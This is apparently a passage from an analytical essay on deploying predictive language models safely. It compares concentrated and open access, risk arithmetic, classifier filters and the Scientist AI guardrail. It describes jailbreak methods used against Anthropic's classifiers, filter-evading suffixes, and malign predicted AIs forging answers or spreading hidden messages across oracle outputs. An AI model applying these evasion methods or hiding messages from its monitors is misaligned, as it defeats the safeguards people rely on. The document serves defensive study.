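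A follower can also save work by distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their estimate, because such a model benefits from the computing spent on the stronger one and so looks more efficient than it was. A follower with access to a stronger model's answers might catch up with less computing than the sixfold figure implies. The lag figures don't separate abilities a developer copied this way from those it developed itself, so they can't show how much distillation contributes.

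Distillation also spreads a capability without the care that went with it. The follower chooses its own questions and trains a new model on the answers. The new model may pick up the original's knowledge and manner, but the answers don't contain the leader's care, which lay in how its staff chose what to ask. The copy has also learned from a large amount of AI-written text. If it remains a predictor, it should then assign a higher probability to an AI having written the next page, which makes careful conditioning harder.

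### Could careful questions spread too?

Copying could also spread careful use. If everyone ends up with the same kind of model, a safe prompt that works for one team should work for the others, and prompts are easy to copy. Hubinger and colleagues hope that other developers will adopt conditioning predictors for their own benefit if it proves competitive with other ways of using AI. Those developers could then apply the safety work done on predictors.

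Some parts of careful conditioning also make a model's output more useful. Adding a date and a source makes a genuine report more likely than speculation, which a hurried competitor also wants. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest having a model imitate a particular researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. Since researchers get far more done on their best days than on their worst, a rival might copy this purely to get more work done, and would get text modeled on a human author as a side effect.

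Asking for less and staying close to the present make the answers less impressive, so a rival gains, or seems to gain, by skipping these precautions. Rivals will probably copy the labels and drop the restraint. That could leave them worse off than if they had copied nothing, because every extra detail can make a request less probable.

The recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic fits this pattern. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss record and proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's record within a month, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Sharing a chart took the two rivals little effort, but they were still discussing limits, which could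 cause a developer that accepted them to fall behind.

Shared tools may spread careful use better than advice does. Everyone in the biology trial took a four-hour course on using language models that covered image tools, but 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image. This may not have mattered, since uploading images didn't predict success at growing cells. A tool could fill in the date and source of every question by default, and ask for confirmation before sending one about the distant future. That would probably have stopped the engineer who asked for an obituary. A hurried competitor might leave the check on if it rarely slowed their work. The builder would need the check on every pass through the loop, and it would have to consider the whole record as well as the latest question. The tool would also help a malicious user, because it would make the answers more likely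 to come from competent people.

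## Is concentrated access safer than dispersed access?

Requiring confirmation before a question about the distant future protects people only if users can't switch to a model without that check. Under concentrated access, one developer controls every copy of the most capable model, whether or not it lets outsiders ask questions, so it can apply the check to everyone. Under dispersed access, several independent parties hold equally capable models, and none can set rules for the others. The ability to apply the check to everyone is an advantage of concentration, but its value depends on how many questions the developer allows, whether it notices its failures, and how the developer itself uses the model.

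### Training, holding and asking

Concentrated access may mean that few organizations can train the model, that few have its weights (the trained parameters needed to run it), or that few have permission to query it. Suppose a company trains a model that nobody else can afford to train. If it keeps the weights and lets only its own staff query the model, then training, possession and permission are all concentrated. If it publishes the weights, only training is still concentrated, because anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the company's checks.

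With hosted access, the company keeps the weights on its own computers and outsiders send in their questions. Most people use the leading models this way. Use may be dispersed among millions of people, but the company still holds the model, sees the questions and can change the rules overnight. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) criticizes this arrangement, arguing that when companies talk about democratizing AI, they mean leasing out broad permission to use it while keeping control. The paper also argues that shared control of large models is illusory because building them takes so much expertise, organization and energy. That may be true of training, but someone who holds a capable model can misuse it without being able to train one.

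The three kinds of concentration also end differently. A company can withdraw permission in minutes, but it can't recall weights that other people have copied. Rivals may catch up with its lead in training within months.

The present market mixes concentrated and dispersed access. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses buy through programming interfaces. That looks concentrated to a small customer, but none of the three companies can set rules for the other two, so access is dispersed if their models are equally capable.

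### A hundred careful questions and one careless one

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a careful question has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a manipulative answer and a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one bad answer in *n* questions, each with risk *p*, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A team that asks 100 careful questions runs a total risk of about 0.1%. One careless question from a colleague adds about 1%, ten times the risk of the 100 careful questions combined.

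If the developer opens the model to the public and people ask a million careful questions, ten answers will be bad on average, and the chance of no bad answers is about 1 in 22,000. After about 69,000 questions, at least one bad answer is more likely than not. To keep the total risk for a million questions at the team's 0.1%, the developer would have to reduce the risk per question to 1 in a billion.

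The public won't always be careful. If 1,000 out of a million questions are careless, they produce ten bad answers on average, about as many as the other 999,000. Blocking every careless question would halve the number of bad answers, but at least one would still be almost certain. A developer that hosts a model for millions of people therefore gives up much of the safety that a small team gets from asking few questions.

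Real questions carry many levels of risk, not just two. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives each question its own risk *pᵢ*, so the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). The paper finds that much of the risk often comes from the few riskiest questions, and that this risk grows predictably as the number of questions increases. Its forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 questions, made from 900 test questions, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. A company that hosts its model can draw test questions from its records, but one that publishes the weights may never find out what people ask.

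In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how often rare failures appear when someone repeats a request. They gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. All five models had safety training, and the requests contained no tricks to get around it. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

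These failures are ordinary compliance with bad requests, not messages from a predicted malign AI, so they provide no evidence about the true value of *p*, though they do support the general form of the arithmetic. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. It is therefore not absurd to assume that two ways of asking could have probabilities as far apart as 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100.

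Asking more questions can sometimes be safer. Suppose a team wants two unrelated research results, each with a natural probability of 1 in 10, and the model gives a malign AI a prior probability of 1 in 10,000. If the team asks for a world with both results, the natural probability is 1 in 100 and the risk that a malign AI forged them is about 1%. If it asks for them separately, each request carries a risk of about 0.1%, or 0.2% in total. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* also favors separate requests when each step is unlikely to succeed.

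The post also argues that a team should eventually stop asking the model questions. As useful answers accumulate, the team becomes better able to succeed without asking another, until asking again is no longer worth the risk. A public service never reaches that point, because new users keep arriving with their own purposes.

### When all the answers share one risk

As Hubinger and colleagues noted, the risks from separate questions may not be independent, because the model's information may already settle whether the worlds it predicts contain malign AIs. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that those worlds contain malign AIs that forge every answer. Then the risk of receiving a forged answer is 1 in 100,000 whether users ask one question or a million.

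The average number of forged answers is ten in both cases. With independent risks, a million users will almost certainly get several forged answers. With a shared risk, they will almost certainly get none, but there is a tiny chance that all million answers will be forged. If a single forged answer could cause a catastrophe, independent risks are therefore far worse. If each forged answer harms only its reader, the expected harm is the same, and the choice is between almost certainly harming a few users and a tiny chance of harming all of them.

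Comparing several answers helps only when their risks are independent. If someone asks a yes-or-no question three times and takes the majority answer, and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being forged, the chance that at least two are forged is about 0.03%. If one fact determines whether all three are forged, the chance stays at 1%. Hubinger and colleagues add that voting works only if a single malign prediction is harmless while the model produces it. It might not be if, for example, the predicted AI would try to hack the computers running the model.

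A team that asks many similar questions about next month probably takes mostly the same risk each time. A million members of the public ask about different dates and add different improbable details, so their risks should be more independent. Overlap between risks therefore limits the total risk more for the small team than for the public service. It could also make dispersed access less dangerous than it looks. If five developers train similar models and ask similar questions, the fifth may add little risk beyond what the first has already taken.

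### Learning from the first failure

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ naive, partly because developers can respond to failed attempts. They consider AI systems that try to cause a catastrophe, and a developer that shuts everything down as soon as it catches one trying. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

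P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

The same reasoning applies to forged answers. Suppose the provider of the million-question service catches nine in ten forged answers before anyone reads them. If the provider never fixes the cause, the chance that at least one reaches a reader is about 63%. If it stops the service at the first one it catches and fixes the cause, the chance drops to 10%.

If five developers each run a service of the same size, the risk depends on whether they tell one another about the forgeries they catch. If each stops only after catching a forgery of its own, the chance that at least one developer lets a forged answer through first is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all five stop when any of them catches one, the chance is 10% again. Concentrated access makes that response automatic, but rivals that share this information could in principle do just as well.

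Catching 90% may be far too optimistic, because a malign author would try to make a forged report look like a good one. If the provider catches only one in ten, there is a 90% chance that a forgery gets through before one is caught, even with an immediate shutdown. Clymer and colleagues also warn that attempts aren't independent, since an attacker who escapes notice may learn to do better next time. Developers have no time to respond if many systems misbehave at once. A shared risk could also leave them no time, because thousands of people might read forged answers in the minute before anyone caught the first.

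This matters less if a bad answer harms only its reader, because the provider can learn from complaints as well as from the forgeries it catches. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would also be low by current standards. In the study of Claude.ai conversations, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality. Hosting a model for millions of people may be reasonable when it risks only such limited harms, but if a harm can't be undone, the first failure may leave no chance to learn from it.

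### When the most optimistic party decides

Suppose five developers have equally good models, and each considers asking its model for a full solution to alignment and building what the answer describes. All five want what is best for everyone. Four decide the risk is too great, but the fifth thinks it is worth taking and goes ahead.

When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever has the most favorable opinion of the action, and that opinion is likely to be too favorable. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done this, and only one of them had to think that a few rabbits would do little harm.

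In their model, an action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* parties estimates it with an independent random error. *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, meaning that *F*(*x*) is the chance of an error no larger than *x*. If *V* is negative, the chance that at least one party wrongly thinks the action worthwhile is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single party then makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody makes it is about 50% with four parties, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting. Real developers also compete for money and prestige, which probably makes the mistake more likely.

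Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The parties can share their evidence, though they may still disagree. Each can also discount its own optimism, as a sensible bidder does when the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the prize. In one version of the model, a party acting alone should go ahead if its estimate is above 0, but each of four parties should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1.

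They can also agree on who decides. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the group's bias towards acting. Concentrated access resembles this rule, because it leaves the decision to whoever holds the model. In the example with five developers, it would reduce the chance of a mistake from 58% to 16%. But a majority vote among the five would reduce it to about 3%, because three of them would have to make the same mistake. So if the developers would respect the result, a vote would be much safer than a single holder. (If they all rely on the same evidence, or ask similar models for advice, their mistakes will tend to coincide. Five parties are then not much worse than one, but a vote is not much better either.)

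The unilateralist's curse can also arise within a single developer. If 200 employees can each query the model as they like, each decides separately whether a use is safe enough, and one overly optimistic employee is enough for a harmful use to go ahead. The benefit of having one holder therefore depends on its rules for staff.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that many people who acted alone did a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and others, and argues that people are already too inclined to conform. The post says that where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, people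 widely understand the harms and well-meaning individuals are only a minor part of the problem.

That last claim fits predictive models poorly, because their dangers are not widely understood and a curious colleague means no harm. One reader of the post also replied that newer technologies are more likely to have irreversible effects. Another suggested a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." This suits predictive models well, since developers can disagree in public about which questions are safe without each testing its own opinion.

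### What a single holder could do

Daniel Ellsberg was an insider, and the public learned about the Pentagon Papers because he broke the rules. Under concentrated access, the sole developer's employees may be the only people who could reveal its misuse of the model. A company that hosts a model can record what its customers ask, but nobody outside the company records what its directors ask. If the directors used the model to plan a campaign against a regulator, the only evidence might be in files they control.

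Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider the extreme case, in which AI gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. They list seizure of power by such a group among the catastrophic risks of AI. This could happen even if the AI did exactly what its controllers wanted. Better prediction and better alignment therefore don't protect against it, but equally capable rivals might.

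Other people think it is vital that the right side develops such AI first. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing it before authoritarian states do. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. These arguments support one country's lead, but they don't imply that one company should hold every copy.

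Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is against everyone's interests, including the likely winner's. They argue that it leaves less time for safety work and gives a country that fears domination a reason to start a war before its rival succeeds. They also doubt that winning would allow one side to dominate the others. They dispute the racers' claim that each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because one side's choice affects the other's, so a country that races may create the rival it fears. This is an important objection to concentration as a goal, because even if a world with one careful holder were safer, the race to become that holder would first lead to years of hurried competition.

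Concentrating access also creates a single point of failure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that when so many businesses depend on three providers, a failure at one could affect many of them at once. Clymer and colleagues point out that shutting down AI systems could do great damage once hospitals, power grids and food suppliers rely on them. This weakens one of the best arguments for concentration, that a provider can stop every copy at the first sign of trouble, because the provider may hesitate if stopping would close hospitals.

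Concentrated access also limits who can check the model. *Counterweights and Complementarities* (2026) objects that concentration shuts independent researchers and smaller businesses out of the most advanced AI and gives a few companies influence over the rules that govern them. The paper's proposed counterweight, blockchain, is much less convincing than its objection. Work by Angell and colleagues illustrates why access matters to researchers. To estimate rare risks efficiently, they altered each model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, then corrected for the change. Outsiders could do this because the weights of all five models were public.

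Open weights can also protect users. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, quotes Kapoor and colleagues, who consider open weights "likely essential" protection against a company reversing its strategy. It also quotes Whittlestone and Ovadya, who held in 2019 that the right degree of openness in each field depends on how the risk of malicious use compares with the risk of concentrated power. According to the review, the two research communities disagree mainly about how much central control is justified.

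Some restrictions are meant to make access unequal. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure, and split it if they choose the same place. Without advice, each gets half on average. If an AI tells only the defender the location, the defender gets three quarters on average. If it tells both, each gets half. In this game, advice helps the defender only if the AI can keep it from the attacker. In most real situations the two sides are less strictly opposed, and the paper also shows that in some games revealing part of the information helps only the defender. But a provider that can't tell its users apart loses one of the main benefits of controlling the model.

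Some proposals try to divide control without removing it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends that open, public and private AI projects compete, much as antitrust law uses competition to restrain powerful companies. Because distributed systems cope badly with shocks that affect everyone, it also calls for central limits and independent oversight bodies that can compel companies to hand over evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on whether anyone can hold the people in control to account. It adds that concentration alone doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow, so anyone who predicts one must also explain why the means of correction would fail.

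The case for concentrating access is strongest when one bad answer could be catastrophic, the holder asks few questions, and outsiders can inspect what the holder does. The case weakens as the holder gives more users access. If nobody can restrain the holder, that is a reason to disperse access instead.

| Arrangement | What it makes easier | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, staff only | Asking few questions; stopping all use at once | Detecting misuse by the developer; limiting its power; sharing the benefits |
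| One developer, hosted access for the public | Seeing what people ask; changing the rules for everyone; sharing the benefits | Avoiding even one bad answer; telling well-meaning users from malicious ones; shutting down without wide disruption |
| Several developers, each hosting its own model | Limiting any one developer's power; switching provider after a failure | Restraining the most optimistic developer; getting all of them to respond to one developer's failure |
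| Open weights | Independent testing; continued use if a company changes its strategy | Seeing what people ask; keeping checks in place; withdrawing a dangerous model |

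## Which questions and answers should a provider block?

With hosted access, the provider can intervene at several points between a user's question and the answer. Suppose one of its employees asks for the price of a share on the day they plan to retire, thirty years from now. The provider could reject the question because of the date, run it through a filter, or send it to an assistant instead of a base model. It could also allow only a number in reply, or check the reply before anyone reads it. Hubinger and colleagues think a safe deployment needs coordination at many scales, starting with simple filters that keep obviously unsafe inputs away from the model. Such filters would have trouble catching the retirement question because nothing about it looks unsafe.

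### Limits on what people may ask

A provider could limit how far ahead a question may reach, which is the easiest limit to explain. In the earlier illustration, a limit of one month would keep the chance that the predicted world contains a malign AI below 0.2%, compared with 45% for thirty years. But a rule that only checks for written dates, such as "1 March 2056", would miss "the day I retire" or a request for a letter from a great-grandchild. The provider would probably need another language model to estimate the latest date the answer depends on. The limit would also need exceptions for distant events whose dates anyone can calculate today, such as an eclipse in 2056 or the last payment on a mortgage.

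Improbable premises are harder to screen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes rejecting a question if its premise is impossible or has a probability below some small threshold. To apply this rule, the provider has to work out what event the user's words describe, such as a laboratory solving alignment by June, and ask the model how likely that event is. It can't use the probability of the exact words, because any particular hundred words are extremely unlikely, even in an ordinary email. It also has to judge all the details together. Five independent details with a probability of 1 in 10 each would all pass a threshold of 1 in 100, but their combined probability is 1 in 100,000.

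The provider would have to set the limit well above the model's estimate of the probability that a malign AI already exists, and raise the limit whenever that estimate rose.

A provider could also refuse requests to predict AI systems. It could easily recognize a request for the diary of a superintelligent AI, but it would miss requests that imply an AI author without naming one, such as a request for a superb game of chess. The rule would also get in the way of novelists and safety researchers.

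Some models would let the provider limit the quality of the output. Hubinger and colleagues discuss decision transformers, which predict the score an output will get before producing it, so that a user can ask for a particular score. A careful user could ask for output no better than good human work, but a careless one could ask for a score far above any the model has seen. For this reason, they consider these models more dangerous than ordinary assistants when the user is careless. The provider could remove that danger by setting the score itself.

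### Input filters

An input filter is usually a second model that reads the question and rates how dangerous it is. A stricter filter misses fewer harmful questions but refuses more harmless ones. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) compared two filters for medical questions. One, built on Claude Sonnet, missed 0.86% of 464 harmful questions and flagged 16% of 100 harmless ones. The other, built on GPT-4.1-mini, missed 5.4% and flagged 45%. The harmless questions came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous, so both filters would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary patients' questions.

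Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model give answers it should refuse. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that filters can often block most existing jailbreaks, especially those not designed to get past a filter. Tests of a model without its filters may therefore exaggerate the danger to a hosted service. Most of the filters added little delay or expense, but some blocked too many harmless requests.

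In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), researchers asked leading models to rate the risk of 49 harmful requests, each ending with extra text that made a smaller filter rate the request as safe. Detection rates for 19 models ranged from 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 96% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models had recognized the harmful request itself and hadn't noticed anything strange about the extra text. This is useful against malicious users, but the retirement question contains no harmful request to recognize.

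Hubinger and colleagues consider an input filter for a problem other than misuse. A predictive model may treat its input as somebody's prompt, and then predict the rest of the prompt instead of the report the user wanted. A second model could let through only text that looks like a genuine observation. They doubt this would work, because some features of the real world are much easier to check than to fake, so the predictive model might detect a fake that the filter's designers couldn't improve.

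### An assistant in place of the base model

A base model continues whatever page it receives, so it may well follow a heading dated 2056 with a table of prices. An assistant is more likely to reply that nobody knows the price and to suggest ways of planning without it. That reply is probably the best protection today for the person who asks the retirement question, although developers didn't train assistants with predicted malign AIs in mind.

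Hubinger and colleagues give a more general reason why assistants might help. Training on text penalizes a model for giving too little probability to things people write, but does much less to stop it from giving some probability to things nobody would write. Training on human approval has roughly the opposite effect. The model can leave out much of what people write as long as people approve of what it does produce. Assistants therefore produce a narrower range of text. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this narrowness, which developers usually regard as a fault, might be an advantage for anyone who wants the model to predict humans.

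The provider also has to stop users from bypassing the assistant. A request without the usual chat formatting can make even a recent assistant continue text like a base model, so the provider should add the formatting itself.

### Shorter answers

A model that can reply only yes or no has little room to manipulate anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. If the operators want more varied answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that.

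An answer's length can be measured in bits, and *n* bits are enough to choose among 2ⁿ answers. A five-bit limit therefore gives the oracle 32 possible answers. A letter from a great-grandchild would contain well over a thousand bits. Even a probability in whole percentages is too long, because it has 101 possible values, or about 6.7 bits. Rounding it to the nearest 5% leaves 21 values, or about 4.4 bits, which is within the limit.

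Short answers can still be useful. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the oracle chooses the most promising research project from a list. The operators fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle based on how much better its choice turned out.

Answers that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Twenty yes-or-no answers, for example, can select one of more than a million messages. Armstrong and O'Rourke worry that an oracle with a long-term goal, or two oracles working together, could spread a dangerous message over several answers. They advise rewarding each answer separately and settling that reward before asking the next question. This removes the oracle's own motive to spread a message across answers, but it would be less effective against a predictive model imitating a malign author, because the author could have planned the whole series.

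Even a one-word answer can be a self-fulfilling prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the worst questions for this design to be those where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely. A malicious expert could also learn a lot from yes-or-no answers by asking whether each of a series of weapon designs would work.

### Checking the answer as the model writes it

Most people want more than a number, so the provider has to check longer answers too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

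An older version checked the question and the answer separately. Testers got past it by scattering a harmful request among harmless material, or by having the model disguise its answer. These tricks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the drop varied so much that attackers could probably find tricks that weaken the model less.

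The next version checked each part of the answer together with the question, and could stop the model partway through. This made disguises easier to detect but needed 50% more computing. To reduce this, Anthropic split the work into two stages. A filter that needs little computing checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate filter. The first filter can flag exchanges readily because they get a second check instead of an immediate refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces while it writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

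Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Filter | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real users' queries refused | Computing, compared with the older filter |
|---|---|---|---|
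| Question and answer checked separately | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| Answer checked together with the question | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 1 in 198,000 | 0.05% | 3.5% |

Anthropic measured the last refusal rate by running the filter alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. At that rate, a service would refuse 500 of every million queries. The version that Anthropic described in 2025 would have refused 3,800.

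One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 are too few to show that the final version is safer than the second. The final version clearly uses much less compute, with no obvious loss of protection. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the testing program had found such an attack against the earlier two-stage filter, using automated tools and considerable effort.

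Refusals probably don't fall evenly on all users. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did, so biologists may be refused more often than the average of 1 in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and a separate filter shared fewer mistakes than two separate filters did. A second check helps much less if it misses the same things as the first, so combining the probe with a separate filter stopped more attacks.

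### The Scientist AI

These filters look for dangerous content. Bengio and colleagues propose estimating how much an answer would raise the chance of a specific harm. In their design, the Scientist AI, a predictor only estimates probabilities, and separate software decides what to release.

Bengio and colleagues would record most of the training text as claims that someone made. One record might be that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true even though the claim is false. During training, a component called the Explainer generates statements that might explain the record, and these must include the claim itself. The predictor must then estimate whether the Earth really is accelerating upward. Since one fact can explain what thousands of people wrote, they expect the predictor to explain text mainly through facts about the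 world and not just imitate how people talk. They call this an assumption that experiments should test.

A user would put the retirement question to this predictor as a statement, such as "the share will cost more than £50 on 1 March 2056", and receive a probability. A base model would produce a page from one possible future, which a malign AI might have written. The Scientist AI is meant to weigh all the possible futures together. Futures that contain a malign AI would still affect the probability through their share prices, but the malign AI would not write the answer. This advantage disappears if the predictor has learned to predict what people would say about the price rather than the price itself. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of extracting what a model has learned.

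Bengio and colleagues also want to keep the predictor from steering events. It trains on a fixed set of data, and developers must not reward it or choose between versions of it based on what happens after people read its answers. For example, suppose a number moves up or down by one at each step, and whatever chance of an upward move the predictor announces, between 25% and 75%, becomes the true chance. The predictor could then steer the number and still be perfectly accurate. To limit this, they want it to treat mirror-image futures alike. If its answers make upward moves more likely at −3, they must make downward moves equally likely at +3, so it can't guide the number to 10 from both sides. It could still guide the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

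Training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective, and prove that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply it. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong safety judgments that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot has 100 users, and its guardrail makes 100 critical judgments about each. If 1% of predictors would get any one judgment wrong, and the errors are independent, the share that would get all 10,000 wrong is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

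The errors may well not be independent. A predictor that had wrongly learned that gradual influence is harmless could make all 10,000 at once. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but it is reassuring only if *C* and *R* are both small, and nobody can calculate either directly. Researchers could show that an estimate of *R* was too low by finding dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the estimate right.

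### Withholding an answer that raises the odds of harm

The guardrail uses the predictor to compare two futures, one in which the system releases an answer and one in which it withholds it. If *H* is the named harm, *c* the context and *q* the answer, the increase in risk is

Δ = logit P(H | c, release q) − logit P(H | c, withhold q), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of a probability is also called its log-odds. If releasing the answer lowers the risk, Δ counts as zero. The system withholds the answer whenever Δ is at least a threshold, α.

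Suppose an answer would raise the chance of a deadly outbreak from 1 to 3 in 10,000. This roughly triples the odds, so Δ is about ln 3, or 1.1. The system withholds the answer if α is 0.5 and releases it if α is 1.5. Log-odds make the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters, whereas the raw increase of 0.02 percentage points would look negligible. However, a rise from 50% to 75% also triples the odds, so it gets the same score even though it adds far more expected harm.

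An earlier experiment shows how much the threshold matters. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a guardrail rejected a simulated agent's actions if their estimated probability of causing death was above a threshold. Over 10,000 episodes, there were no deaths when the threshold was low and frequent deaths when it was higher. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many deaths at a threshold of 10%. This is expected if the agent acts repeatedly, since ten actions with a 9% risk each have a combined risk of 61%.

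Bengio and colleagues leave people the difficult choice of which harms a guardrail should check for. A guardrail that checks only for outbreaks won't protect a user from losing their savings. The design also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. That seems right for a request for a weapon design, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may take them anyway if they get no answer.

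The safety argument excludes deliberate misuse, but the guardrail may still stop some of it, because its estimate should include what readers are likely to do with the answer. Bengio and colleagues also exclude adversarial queries, which are written to mislead the system. Marking text as a claim should help against these. If a web page contained a hidden instruction, the predictor would receive it only as a record of what the page said. How well this protects the system remains to be tested.

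Bengio and colleagues also don't show that their guarantees hold when several predictors interact, as they would in a stock market where rival firms each use one. The paper contains no experiments, and the design requires a new predictor that doesn't start from an existing language model. A provider could apply the same withholding rule to a current model's estimates of harm, but the paper's safety argument wouldn't cover that model.

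### When small risks add up

With α at 0.5, the guardrail would release a hundred answers that each raise the log-odds of an outbreak by 0.05, because each is far below the threshold. If the effects add, together the answers raise the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. A 0.01% chance of an outbreak would become about 1.5%.

Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the risk from the whole deployment. Enforcing it still requires working out how the effects of different answers combine. Two answers that contain the same fact may do no more harm than one, but the hundredth answer may supply the step that makes the other 99 dangerous.

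A provider could give each user a risk budget. With a budget of 1, the service could release twenty answers with a risk of 0.05 each before asking a person to review the record. The Scientist AI's predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the surrounding software would have to track the total. That software could also pass the user's earlier questions to the guardrail, so that it evaluates each new answer as an addition to what the user already has.

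*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) describes a statistical way to limit total risk. A provider would use past cases with known outcomes to decide which new answers are safe enough to release. The paper distinguishes the average harm per question from the average harm per released answer. If a provider receives 10,000 questions, answers 1,000 of them, and ten of those answers do harm, the harm rate is 0.1% per question but 1% per released answer. Limiting the rate per question also limits the expected total, so a 0.1% limit would mean at most ten expected harmful answers per 10,000 questions. This could work well for common harms that people report, but it is much less useful against a forged research report, because the provider's past cases would wrongly list any undetected forgery as harmless.

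Some filters already read more than one message. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) compares guards that check each message separately with guards that give the whole conversation a single score. The second kind is more likely to notice a request that becomes harmful gradually. In the multi-turn attacks on medical AI in *MultiTurnPSB*, 78.8% of answers were unsafe by the fourth turn. Using a filter to attach safety tags to risky questions cut this to 26.6%. A tag could help even if it named the wrong kind of risk.

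Reading the whole conversation doesn't help if the user starts a new one. Keeping a record of each user's questions covers that case, but a user can avoid it by opening a second account unless the provider vets its users.

Records of individual users also miss harm that many people cause together. In the bank example, a forecast could fulfil itself once half the depositors acted on it. One depositor's question adds almost nothing to the risk, so every user would stay within budget while the bank failed. To prevent this, the provider would have to count similar answers across all users and stop giving the forecast before too many depositors had it.

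### Questions that look innocent

The retirement question would pass most of these checks. It doesn't mention weapons or AI, its premise is almost certain to come true, and an output filter wouldn't flag a column of share prices. A limit on time span would catch it if the filter worked out the date. Otherwise, the user depends on the assistant declining or giving an answer short enough to limit the damage.

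A filter for such questions would also stop many that aren't risky. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 of every million questions were careless. If a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it stops 900 careless questions and 9,990 others, so about eleven of every twelve questions it stops are blocked by mistake. It would be better to send flagged questions to a second, more accurate check, as Anthropic does, or to ask the user to choose a nearer date.

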